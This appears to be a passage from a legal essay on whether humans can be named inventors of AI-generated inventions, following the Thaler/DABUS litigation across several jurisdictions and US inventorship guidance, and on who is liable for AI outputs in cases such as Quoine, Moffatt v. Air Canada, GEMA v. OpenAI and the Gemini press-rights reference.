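The generalisation is almost certainly true, because people build every AI system and switch it on. But the judges expressly left open whether making, owning or possessing a system is enough to make someone the inventor, or whether the inventor must have contributed more directly, such as by specially programming or training the system, starting the search, or checking and choosing among the results. If the law requires a more direct contribution, a system could have had plenty of human preparation and still produce a container that no human significantly influenced. The judges wrote that a human contribution remains identifiable whatever the answer, but that seems to follow only if remote preparation counts.

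The two halves of the ruling are also in some tension. German law names inventors partly to honour human creativity, which is one reason DABUS can't be named, so it is odd to give the honour to a man who denies having been creative. On the judges' reasoning, inventorship is a legal assessment of what somebody did, and Thaler may have underrated his own part. But that answer depends on establishing what his part was, which nobody in Germany had done.

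### Switzerland: the man who sent it to his lawyers

Thaler's Swiss application covered the container and the beacon, and the Swiss patent office refused it in March 2024. On appeal, he asked the court to accept DABUS as the inventor, failing that to accept no inventor, and failing that to accept himself as the system's owner. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025), Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, held a public hearing in October 2024 and then requested more evidence. Thaler supplied a declaration about how DABUS had come to make the invention.

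The court rejected DABUS as an inventor on familiar grounds, though one point was particular to Switzerland. The German text of the 1954 statute contained the phrase "the person of the inventor", and a 1976 revision dropped "person". The judges found that lawmakers had wanted to match international rules and had shown no intention of admitting inventors who weren't human. They conceded that nobody had been thinking of AI at the time and that Thaler could reasonably ask for an up-to-date reading. But people still take part whenever an AI system is used, and those people may deserve recognition or even the patent. The judges also saw no room to interpret the statute as letting an applicant name nobody, because it requires the applicant to name the inventor.

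The judges then reviewed legal scholars' views on which human qualifies as the inventor. Some favour the person who supplies the data, if they combined different datasets and designed a special set-up for collecting them. Others favour the user who gives the system a problem to solve. According to the court, most favour whoever sees the output and recognises it as a patentable invention. The judges found this view understandable, since patentability depends on the result rather than how it was reached, and people can patent things they discover by accident. They also sympathised with scholars who say the system's owner doesn't qualify, because paying for the means of invention has never made someone an inventor.

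The court set out these views but largely avoided choosing between them. It said that someone who influences an AI system through several relevant contributions is at least a plausible co-inventor. Both sides agreed that Thaler had been involved in providing data and training DABUS, and that he had passed the invention to his patent attorneys. They disagreed about whether he had done anything else. Thaler relied on his own article to show that DABUS had worked without being given a problem. The patent office replied that this was technically impossible, but did not say what further human help DABUS must have had. The judges doubted Thaler's account but left the question open because they thought the agreed facts were enough.

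Thaler had written in his declaration that the system turned its chains of concepts into ordinary language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". The court concluded that he had received the finished solutions and had taken the decisive step himself by recognising that they were an invention worth protecting.

The court inferred a lot from that sentence. Thaler had long maintained that the machine had identified the novelty of its own idea. He could have forwarded the text to his lawyers because he saw what was inventive in it, because the machine had marked it as important, or because he wanted the lawyers to tell him what was inventive. The first explanation is reasonable for an AI developer reading a description of a drinks container, but the court did not explain why it chose that one over the other two.

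The Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), makes the test look firmer than it is in the judgment. It describes an inventor as someone who contributes substantially to the AI's data processing, recognises the outcome as a patentable invention and applies for a patent. Applying for the patent can hardly be a general requirement, since employers usually do that for their employees' inventions.

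The judges told the patent office to resume examining the application with Thaler as the inventor, so he had not yet won a patent. Because he had obtained only his third choice, the judges counted him as one-sixth successful and charged him five-sixths of the court costs.

### The European Patent Office: the same sentence on another form

On 22 December 2023, two days after he lost in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler filed papers for divisional applications at the British and European patent offices. A divisional application splits off from an earlier application and can keep its filing date. On both official forms he named himself as the inventor, and to each he attached an addendum stating that DABUS had conceived the invention, that he owned, built, trained and used DABUS, and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The two sets of papers matched closely, and the British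 addendum referred to "this European patent application".

Examiners at the European Patent Office refused the European application in November 2024, and a board of appeal upheld the refusal on 5 February 2026. The board agreed with the German court on the general principle that an AI system needs some human input or influence, so it may be possible to identify people who made a "causal contribution" to its output, and they can be inventors. The 2021 board had left lawmakers to deal with AI-generated inventions that nobody was entitled to patent. The new board largely closed this gap by assuming that there is normally a human who can be named as the inventor.

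But these remarks did not decide the case. The office checks only whether the papers clearly identify an inventor, not whether the designation is accurate, and the board said it was not its task to decide how much a human must contribute. Thaler lost because the form named him as the inventor and the addendum contradicted this. He pointed out that he had not ticked the box for additional inventors, but the board treated the addendum as part of the form.

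He had also offered a softer addendum, in which he said he had "caused" DABUS "to conceive of" the invention. The board took "conceived" to mean that DABUS was still essentially the inventor. In the same addendum, he credited DABUS with identifying what was new and important about the invention, which the board called "the core work of an inventor".

Thaler then submitted, in German, the sentence that the German judges had accepted. The board found it unclear and inconsistent because of the form it appeared on. The European form is for applicants who are not the inventor or not the only inventor, so someone who reads on it that Thaler caused DABUS to generate the invention may wonder whether DABUS is meant to be the other inventor. The German form is also for applicants who are sole inventors, and on it Thaler had stated that the inventor was the applicant.

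This difference is real but small. Thaler's was the only name in the space for the inventor, and by 2026 everyone involved knew that a machine couldn't lawfully be named there. The board's position is easier to accept because an applicant can solve the problem by leaving the sentence out. Thaler did so in January 2026, giving only his own name and crossing out the form's heading about applicants who are not the inventor. The board accepted that the new form might, on its face, have overcome the objection, but refused to consider it because it came too late. The chairman of the examining division had twice invited Thaler to file a new request in 2024, and he had declined. In *DABUS at the European Patent Office*, the law firm CMS advises applicants to name a human clearly and attach no commentary that contradicts the name.

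### Britain: an inventor who says he is not one

The British office had refused the matching papers in August 2024. Its hearing officer, Andrew Bushell, relied on an earlier form on the same application, in which Thaler had stated that he identified no person as the inventor. Bushell saw "clear evidence on file" that Thaler had never believed himself to be the inventor, and would not accept his change of mind.

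Thaler appealed to the High Court, where Michael Tappin KC, sitting as a deputy judge, decided *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* on 1 September 2025. Thaler said that his view of the facts had not changed, but that the Supreme Court had changed his understanding of the law. Tappin found this illogical, because the Supreme Court had confirmed that a machine cannot be an inventor and had changed nothing about what makes a human one. But a person's belief can change for a bad reason, so Tappin judged Thaler only by the papers he had filed with his latest form. Thaler still lost, because the addendum repeated his claim that DABUS was the inventor. The office had instead counted his long history of making that claim against him.

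Although the office may not investigate plausible statements of inventorship, Tappin held that it can reject one that is "obviously defective", even if it names a human. He imagined an employer who lists himself and Dr X as inventors, but adds that Dr X devised the invention and that he himself is merely the employer. The office could see without investigating that the employer had misunderstood the question. In Tappin's view, Thaler's addendum had the same flaw. It identified DABUS as the deviser, and the remark about "traditional criteria" could only mean that Thaler had not contributed enough to be even a co-inventor.

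Thaler argued that the law was too uncertain for anyone to call his belief defective. He suggested that a person might qualify as the inventor by training, designing or owning the system, causing it to generate the invention, or being the first to appreciate its output. Tappin declined to discuss what is sufficient and did not rely on the German and Swiss rulings because they arose under different legislation.

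Tappin agreed with Thaler that the office would not have objected to an applicant who named himself and did not mention the AI, as its barrister had conceded in the earlier litigation. An applicant who discloses the AI's role is at the same disadvantage at the European Patent Office. Tappin suggested that a duty to identify AI-generated inventions might be worth considering, but said this was not a matter for him. Frankness was only part of Thaler's difficulty, however. He could have disclosed that DABUS produced the design and still claimed that his own part amounted to devising it, but he wrote that it did not.

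The application also failed because Tappin held that its parent had lapsed automatically in June 2021, when the deadline for naming an inventor passed. The divisional, filed in May 2022, therefore could not keep the parent's filing date. The office thought that, without that date, Thaler's own earlier publication would very probably have deprived the invention of novelty.

On 21 November 2025, in a further judgment in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, Tappin refused permission to appeal, but Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal for it. His new lawyers had argued that the inventor is whoever "caused something which had never been made before to be made", and conceded that this was "gnomic". They also claimed credit for Thaler under the rule that a master is responsible, which is a principle about blame. Tappin could not recall hearing the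 argument before and saw no real prospect that it would succeed.

| What Thaler proposed | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thaler alone | Switzerland | Accepted |
| Thaler alone | European Patent Office | Not considered, because it came too late |
| Thaler, "who caused" DABUS to generate the invention | Germany | Accepted |
| The same sentence, in German | European Patent Office | Refused as unclear |
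| Thaler, with a note in the description that DABUS created the invention | Germany | Refused as unclear |
| Thaler, with an addendum that he "caused" DABUS to conceive it | European Patent Office | Refused as contradictory |
| Thaler, with an addendum that he is not an inventor "under traditional criteria" | European Patent Office, Britain | Refused as contradictory or obviously defective |

Thaler's contribution was presumably the same in every row. Only the Swiss court asked whether it was enough.

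### Who causes an invention?

A test based only on causation would count too many people as inventors, including whoever paid for the electricity. The German requirement of a significant influence would exclude some of them, but no court has yet had to apply it to competing claims. Suppose a software company sells a general research system to a paint maker, and a harbour authority supplies records of how ships' hulls decay. A technician starts the system on her manager's instructions, it proposes sixty coatings, and a chemist notices that one of them should keep barnacles off.

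The technician is the easiest to exclude, because German law doesn't count work done on someone else's instructions. If she had pressed the button on her own initiative, the answer would be less certain, since the German judges listed starting the search among the acts that might be enough. But they also said that a contribution must matter to the solution, and pressing the button started the search without affecting which coating the system found.

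The software company influenced the result much more, but it influenced every other customer's results in the same way. If that were enough, the maker of a popular AI system would be a joint inventor of a vast number of inventions it had never heard of, and could claim a share of the patents. German applicants must also declare that, as far as they know, nobody else took part in the invention, and users of the system could no longer honestly declare that. A contract could transfer the company's share of the rights, but it would not make the declaration true. The company has a much better claim if it built the system to solve this particular problem. Thaler accepted this in 2019, when he told the British patent office that a person might qualify as an inventor by developing a program for a particular problem, by skilfully selecting its data, or by identifying its output as inventive.

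The same distinction settles most claims by people who supply data. The harbour authority kept its records for other reasons and contributed nothing aimed at a coating. A scientist who designed new measurements so that the system could learn what barnacles avoid would have a stronger claim. The manager's claim depends on how much of the solution his request determined. "Find a better paint" determines none of it, while a detailed list of what the coating must and must not contain might determine a good part.

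According to the Swiss court, most scholars would choose the chemist as the inventor. One objection is that she got involved after the system had produced the coating, so she can't have caused it. The best reply is that the system produced sixty proposals without identifying which were any good, and she settled what the invention was by picking one. This reply gets weaker the more sorting the machine does. If the system had tested the coatings in simulation and recommended one, and she had merely passed the recommendation on, her choice would have settled very little. Thaler says something close to this happened with DABUS.

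The Swiss judges avoided the difficulty by adding Thaler's contributions together. He had helped to provide the data, trained the system and received the result, and together these were enough to make him the inventor. This method works when one person does everything. At the paint maker, the same amount of human work might be split among four people, none of whom did enough to qualify, and the invention would then have no inventor. A court could avoid this result by lowering the threshold for each person, but then it would be hard to exclude the software company as an inventor.

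## 2024 to 2026: US patents and the human who must have conceived the idea

In Germany, a person may count as an inventor for causing an AI system to produce an invention. American law requires a person to have conceived the invention, which is harder to show if the idea first appeared in an AI system's output. In 2022 the Federal Circuit left open whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI, so the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance for its examiners in February 2024, which it replaced in November 2025.

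### A test borrowed from joint inventors

The ordinary test of conception is awkward to apply when a machine supplies part of the idea. If an engineer works out half of a new valve and an AI system works out the rest, she did not form the whole idea herself, and there is no second person to name. In the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), the office borrowed the rules for joint inventors, each of whom needs to contribute only part of an invention. The Federal Circuit had set out three requirements in *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.* (1998), now known as the Pannu factors. A joint inventor must:

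- contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or to its reduction to practice, which means making or testing a working version;
- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality, measured against the whole invention;
- do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the art to the real inventors.

Anyone who fails one of these is not an inventor. The office reasoned that a person who works alone with an AI system should have to meet them too. Examiners were to apply them separately to each of a patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers. They were to reject any claim to which no human had contributed significantly, even if people had devised everything in the other claims.

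The office added that someone who only gives a system a problem may not be an inventor, but could become one by constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution. It said that someone who merely recognises that the output is an invention is "not necessarily an inventor", particularly if the output's properties and use would be apparent to a person of ordinary skill. Building or training a system for a specific problem can make someone an inventor, but owning or overseeing one does not by itself.

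The office also published two hypothetical examples, one about a transaxle for a remote-controlled car and the other about a cancer drug. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2024), both emphasise that people who use AI can be inventors if they contribute significantly to the invention and recognise and appreciate it.

The guidance includes an example from *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), a case about treating tumours with antibodies. One of the scientists, Dr Freeman, used an automated search tool to find similar biological sequences in a database, then ran experiments showing that several types of tumour produce PD-L1, a protein that helps to suppress the immune response. The court held that Freeman was a joint inventor, although he had not thought of the treatment. His use of search software did not count against him. His work fits the three factors well because it was a new discovery and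 an essential step towards the treatment.

Freeman's human collaborators supplied the rest of the idea. Under the 2024 guidance, a scientist in his position could apparently have been the sole inventor if an AI system had supplied the rest instead. The guidance therefore allowed patents on inventions that no human had fully conceived.

### The replacement

In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew this approach. It reasoned that the Pannu factors are used to decide which of several people are joint inventors. Because an AI system is not a person, joint inventorship does not arise when one person works with AI. The factors still apply when several people use AI together. A person working alone with AI must meet the ordinary test of conception for every feature of the claimed invention.

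On paper, this is stricter for someone working alone, who previously needed to contribute only a significant part. But Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the change came from a new administration, not from new law, since both versions rest on the same rulings. They also argue that examiners are now supposed to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. The instructions to examiners support this. Both versions presume that the named inventors are the real ones, but in 2024 the office also told examiners to look carefully for evidence that they were not. It did not repeat that instruction in 2025, so examiners have less reason to check whether applicants meet the higher standard.

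In 2024, the patent office warned that posing a problem to an AI system or recognising a good answer might not make a scientist an inventor. Its new guidance keeps the rule that a general goal or research plan is not conception, but does not mention recognising an AI system's output. A scientist who posed the problem and recognised the answer could argue that she conceived the invention because she knew every feature of it by the time she applied for the patent. An opponent could answer that she had learned the idea from the machine and so had not conceived it.

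The office addressed recognition only for plant patents, which protect new plant varieties. The inventor of a plant must have contributed to creating it, recognized that it was unique, and reproduced it. The office says this also applies to plants that people develop with AI. The rule comes from a ruling on the separate plant patent statute, so it is limited evidence of what conception requires for other kinds of patents.

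The 2025 guidance also requires a US application that relies on an earlier foreign filing for its priority date to share at least one human inventor with that filing. An applicant therefore cannot rely on a foreign application that names only an AI system. If the foreign application names a human and an AI system, the US application must list only the human.

Neither version binds the courts. The office wrote in 2024 that its guidance did not have the force of law. A judge would turn to earlier rulings, particularly *Burroughs Wellcome*, the 1994 case about the drug AZT.

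### Having an idea and confirming it

In that case, the Federal Circuit accepted that the government scientists who tested AZT on HIV were more than a "pair of hands". They used their own patented cell line and interpreted results that very few others could have. That did not make them inventors of the treatment, because the company's idea was already complete.

Several of the judges' other points matter for AI. To conceive a chemical compound, a person must know both what it is and how to make it, but their reasons for choosing it are irrelevant. The inventor also needs evidence from the time of conception, such as a draft application, because nobody else can observe a mental act. If later experiments show that the idea was still unsettled, conception may not be complete until one of them succeeds.

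The appeal judges sent the sixth patent, on raising the count of certain immune cells, back to the trial court because the evidence conflicted. The trial judge had thought that the company's scientists must have known that stopping the virus would raise the count. But a government scientist had testified that nobody knew whether the cells could recover, and an earlier drug, suramin, had shown some activity against the virus without apparently raising the count. The appeal judges held that the question was whether the named inventors actually had the effect in mind, not whether a skilled person could have thought of it.

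Judge Lourie disagreed about that patent. He thought the higher cell count was an inevitable result of the treatment, and compared separating them to calling aspirin and its pain-relieving mechanism two inventions. He also gave a different reason why the government scientists had not invented the treatment: "the invention had already been made", so the quality of their contribution was irrelevant.

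His reasoning leads to a different result when the earlier idea came from a machine. A machine cannot be an inventor, so arguably nobody has yet made an invention when a scientist first reads the machine's output, and she could be the first to conceive it. The majority's reasoning helps her less, because they required each joint inventor to help arrive at the settled idea, and testing an already complete idea does not do that. None of the judges was considering an idea that came from a machine.

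### A chemist and fifty candidates

Suppose a chemist wants a spray to protect wheat from a fungus. She gives an AI model that goal, and it returns 50 new compounds, each with its structure and a method of making it. She tests them, and number 31 kills the fungus but washes off in the rain. She designs a version with a longer, waxier chain so that it clings to the leaves. During the trials, she also notices that seedlings sprayed with number 31 survive frost, which neither she nor the model had predicted. She applies for a patent with three claims: the altered compound, the use of number 31 against frost, and number 31 itself.

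The chemist conceived the altered compound because she worked out its full structure and knew how to make it. Most of the molecule came from the model, but inventors may build on what they learn elsewhere. In 1853 the US Supreme Court said it made no difference whether Samuel Morse, the telegraph inventor, got his information from books or from experts. A court that followed the 2024 approach might ask whether the new chain was a significant change or a routine one. If the model had proposed the chain when she asked how to make the compound stick, her claim to the altered compound would be no stronger than her claim to number 31.

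She also conceived the use against frost, although she was not looking for it. The model never suggested it, and she was the first to think of it. Similarly, in the dispute over the immune cells, the first person to realise that AZT could raise their count had a claim that the inventors of the treatment did not automatically share. If a technician had noticed the frost effect and told her about it, the technician would probably be the inventor of the claim to that use.

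Number 31 is the hard case. The chemist may have spent most of her time testing the candidates, but under *Burroughs Wellcome*, finding out that a complete idea works is not part of conceiving it. Her best argument is that she had only 50 guesses until her experiments showed which one worked. In 2024 the USPTO accepted that a successful experiment on an AI system's output could sometimes be a significant contribution. But the patent claim here covers a compound, and the model had specified the compound's structure and how to make it before she tested anything.

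IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* suggests another argument for people who choose among a machine's proposals. If an engineer can say what makes one candidate succeed where the rest fail, her explanation amounts to a description of the invention with the precision that the law demands. Such an explanation would be good evidence that the chemist understands number 31, but weaker evidence that she conceived it, because she could have worked out the explanation after the model gave her the compound, and under *Burroughs Wellcome* an inventor's reasons are irrelevant.

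Probably no human conceived compound 31, though the chemist could reasonably argue from Lourie's reasoning that she did. The patent office would probably accept her as the inventor anyway, since it presumes that she is. Whether she conceived it would matter if she sued a competitor for selling the compound and the competitor challenged the patent.

### Two patents and a missing man

In a case unrelated to AI, the Federal Circuit showed how serious a mistake in naming inventors can be. Fortress Iron, an American company, sells railings. In 2013 its owner, Matthew Sherstad, thought of a preassembled panel of vertical cables, and an employee, Kevin Burt, sketched it. The cables in the prototype rotated when tightened. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control firm, Hua-Ping Huang and Alfonso Lin, suggested changes that went into the final design. Fortress obtained two patents that named only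 Sherstad and Burt as inventors.

In 2021 Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, which learned about Huang and Lin during the litigation. Fortress agreed that both were joint inventors and had Lin added to the patents. It could not find Huang, who had left his job in 2016 without giving contact details.

US law allows the patent office to correct the list of inventors if all the parties apply together. A court can also order a correction after giving "all parties concerned" notice and a hearing. Fortress conceded that it could not use the patent office route. It argued that a court could still correct the patents because Huang was not a party concerned, since being named could only benefit him. On 2 April 2026, in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc.*, Judge Lourie held for a unanimous court that an omitted joint inventor is a party concerned whether or not he stands to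 lose anything. Fortress could not notify Huang, so the court could not correct the patents.

Under the statute, a mistake about inventors does not invalidate a patent if it can be corrected. Lourie inferred that an uncorrectable mistake does invalidate it, and rejected Fortress's argument that naming one true inventor is enough. Both patents were therefore invalid. The court did not have to decide whether Huang's suggestions made him an inventor, because both sides agreed that they did.

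In May, Fortress asked for a rehearing. Its lawyers, Storm and May (2026), argued in *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* that Huang's rights had passed to his employer under Chinese law and then to Fortress, so he had no stake left. They warned that the ruling lets any joint inventor destroy a patent by refusing to be named, for instance after moving to a competitor. They also revealed that Fortress had found Huang after the decision and that its requests to add him were pending at the patent office.

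### If there is nobody to add

Fortress could at least have saved its patents by finding Huang sooner. In *Who Invented That?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring considers a patent that names a human inventor when litigation reveals that an AI system alone conceived the invention. The named person would have to be removed from the patent, and the law would not allow the AI system to be named instead. The firm concludes that there would appear to be no way to save the patent.

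The inference is sound if nobody conceived any of the invention. The rule on corrections covers naming people who are not inventors as well as leaving inventors out, and this mistake could not be corrected. But *Fortress Iron* adds little, because a patent on an invention without a human inventor was already vulnerable after the Federal Circuit's DABUS ruling. The outcome for the chemist's patent is less clear. She conceived two of the three inventions, so the list of inventors is correct for the patent as a whole. A court could reject her claim to number 31 and uphold the other two. The judges in *Fortress Iron* did not consider this situation, because the list of inventors in that case was wrong.

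A competitor would also need clear and convincing evidence that the patent is invalid, because, as IPWatchdog points out, courts presume that patents are valid. Fortress had conceded the crucial fact, but if the chemist said that she had conceived number 31, the competitor would have to prove that she had not, and poor records would make that difficult.

This protection has limits. A competitor can demand documents and question witnesses, which is how Digger learned about Huang and Lin. A company that wants to buy or license the patent can decline the deal if the records are unclear. In a derivation proceeding, where one applicant accuses another of taking the invention from them, the patent owner may have to show who invented what.

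IPWatchdog recommends keeping the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them. The chemist's records would help her prove that she designed the altered compound, but they would also show that number 31 was already in its final form on the model's list. A company that relied mostly on the machine may therefore be safer with poor records, at least in court, where the challenger has the burden of proof.

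### "Tool" as a finding and as a rule

The USPTO classified all AI systems as tools without testing any. In 2023 it had asked the public about AI and inventorship, heard 32 speakers and received 69 written comments. The American Intellectual Property Law Association wrote that people still make the core inventive decisions. An international federation of patent attorneys thought that AI was becoming able to make patentable contributions when a human had arguably only directed it to a problem.

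In 2024 the office acknowledged this disagreement without resolving it. It wrote that an AI system, "like other tools", may do things that would count as inventing if a human did them. In 2025, without citing new evidence about what AI systems can do, it likened them to laboratory equipment but accepted that they may "generate ideas".

Classifying an AI system as a "tool" therefore means that it cannot be a joint inventor, however much it contributes. To support this rule, the office quoted a 1985 ruling that inventors may use the "services, ideas, and aid of others". That principle also covers human helpers, but they do become joint inventors if they contribute enough to the conception.

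The law firm Volpe Koenig argues that no other classification would work. If an AI system could be a joint inventor, a patent that left it out would have the same defect as Fortress's patents. Nobody could correct the defect, because the law does not allow a machine to be named as an inventor, so a great many existing patents might be invalid. This is a good practical reason to keep the rule, but it would apply equally to a system that did most of the inventing, so it doesn't show how much AI systems contribute.

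Calling the model a tool rules it out as an inventor, but the chemist must still show that she conceived compound number 31 to count as its inventor. The commentaries by Crowell & Moring, Volpe Koenig and IPWatchdog cite no court ruling on who conceived an invention that a human made with AI. They rely on the DABUS decision and on cases about human collaborators.

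## 2019 to 2026: who answers for what an AI system does

The courts that refused to name DABUS as an inventor could leave its container without one, but when an AI system causes harm, someone always bears the loss, even if only the person harmed.

A federal appeals court in Denver faced an early version of the problem in *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972). A driver had an accident after his car insurance lapsed, then paid the overdue premium. State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident, and the company argued that it should not be bound by the computer's mistake. The judges wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held State Farm to the policy.

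They had two reasons, which they did not separate: State Farm had chosen to run its business with a computer, and the computer did only what people had told it to do. Both were true in 1972, so it hardly mattered which one decided the case. Only the first applies when a machine does something nobody told it to do.

### Ten bitcoin for one ether

The second reason mattered more in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), because that dispute depended on what somebody knew. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies with a program that its owner, Maxime Boonen, had written in June 2016. Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd* explains that he had included "deep prices", which were extreme enough to make a trade worthwhile for B2C2 however uncertain the market was.

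In April 2017 a fault at the exchange Quoine cut its platform off from outside market prices. The platform wrongly calculated that some customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought the currency ether for them at whatever price was available. That was B2C2's deep price of about ten bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the going rate. No human was watching when the trades went through. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

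Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which, roughly, lets a person escape a contract if he was mistaken about one of its terms and the other side knew. The trial judge rejected this defence in 2019. Four of the five appeal judges agreed with him in 2020, so Quoine was liable for reversing the trades, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports.

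According to Asia Law Network, the majority first held that the doctrine did not apply, regardless of what anyone knew, because the mistake concerned how the platform worked, not the terms of the trades. They still went on to consider whose knowledge would count, when that person had to have it, and what kind of knowledge it had to be.

The appeal judges considered the state of mind of Boonen, who wrote the software. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that they chose him because a program works within limits its programmer sets and generally does only what he programmed it to do. The trial judge had considered Boonen's state of mind only as of the time he wrote the software. The appeal judges also considered it from then until each contract was made, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application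 of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a trader making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They concluded that he had not.

Unlike anything said about DABUS, this was a finding of fact. Boonen gave evidence, and the judges could compare his explanation with his code.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of them, which was that something had gone badly wrong.

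### If nobody chose the price

Fu points out in *Algorithmic Contracts* that contract law traditionally expects human thought when the parties make their agreement. The majority in *Quoine* relied on human thought from before the agreement, an approach that works only if someone had relevant thoughts then.

Suppose a fruit wholesaler lets a system that learns from experience set its prices. The system learns to offer lemons at 40 times the usual price just after midnight, which is profitable because a rival's buying software sometimes fails at that hour. Nobody at the wholesaler chose the price or knows why it is profitable. Under the majority's test, the wholesaler did not know about the failure, so the rival has to pay for the lemons.

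The longer period helps a little. If a manager sees the midnight sales in a weekly report and leaves the system running, she knows about them before the next sale. But a manager who never opens the report would be in a better position than one who reads it, unless the court asks what she should have noticed. Mance's test suits learning systems better because nobody needs to have known anything in advance, but it makes contracts less certain, since almost any windfall can look like a mistake in hindsight.

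The majority confined their reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. This may be the wrong place to draw the line. An image generator with a fixed seed is very nearly deterministic, yet its builders don't know what picture it will produce. Boonen's knowledge was worth examining because he had picked the price himself.

*Quoine* also did not test the more basic question of whether a program can make a binding contract for the business that uses it, because neither side disputed that it could. The judges considered a programmer's state of mind only to decide whether one side could get out of the contract.

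### An airline and its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount for bereaved travellers within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page that said the opposite. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims.

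In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He thought it should be obvious that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot.

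Air Canada never explained its argument, which Rivers read as a claim that the chatbot was a separate entity. People often overstate this by citing the case as one in which an airline pleaded that its chatbot was a person. The airline also gave Rivers no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision does not bind other tribunals.

The ruling is useful because it rests on few facts. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers, and it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the answers were right. Rivers did not ask whether anyone had programmed the wrong answer or could have predicted it. This reasoning, the first of the two reasons in *Bockhorst*, applies equally well to a system that learns.

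### German courts and the user's prompt

German judges have been stricter. In February 2024 the regional court in Kiel ruled against the operator of a business information portal whose software had wrongly reported that a company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The operator said that the process was fully automatic. The court held it directly responsible because it had deliberately used the software to publish such information.

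In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Grok had posted from its own account on the social network X that Campact, a campaign group, was funded by taxpayers. The court treated the false statement as xAI's own. The order decided only that xAI could not repeat the statement for the time being.

OpenAI tried a different argument in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which a Munich regional court decided in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, more or less accurately, when a user simply asked for them. OpenAI replied that the user produces the output by writing the prompt and should therefore answer for any infringement.

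The court disagreed and held that OpenAI, not the user, had reproduced the songs. It reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and was responsible for their memorising the lyrics, while the users had asked only simple questions. The judges also found infringement in the models themselves, because the lyrics could be recovered from them. They rejected GEMA's separate complaint that garbled versions of the lyrics had harmed the songwriters' reputations.

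The ruling was not final when the court issued it, and OpenAI said it disagreed. The court's reasoning depends heavily on the prompts being simple. A user who pasted in half a song and prompted the model for the rest line by line would have contributed much more to the result, and the court did not say how it would rule in that case.

### A singer, a lake and some dolphins

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, will soon rule on a related case. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over answers its chatbot Gemini gave between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. A Hungarian court referred questions to the Court of Justice. One of the court's advocates general, who advise the judges before they decide, published his view on 3 November 2026.

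The publisher's example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), an unknown user asked Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, gave its depth and volume, and reported that critics feared for the environment, none of which was in the article.

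The adviser, Maciej Szpunar, thought that retrieving an article and reusing it in an answer can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got round an effective barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as bad news for the company, but, as Rijo points out, Szpunar also thought the dolphin summary probably did not meet the test for infringement. An answer that invents most of its details has copied little, though it might be actionable for other reasons if the inventions harm somebody.

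Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, treats whether the provider carries out these acts as a separate question. His answer, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), is that the provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

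Szpunar's test considers what kind of service the company chose to offer and what it did about the known risks, whereas the Munich court asked who had determined the content of the answer. Under his test, a provider could escape responsibility for an answer that its system composed entirely by itself, if copying was not part of the business and the safeguards were good. This would be harder if the provider advertised the chatbot as a way to read the news. His opinion does not bind the judges, who began deliberating after he delivered it.

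### A false accusation without a remedy

Claimants do not always win, even when a chatbot's statement is plainly false. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the accusation was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

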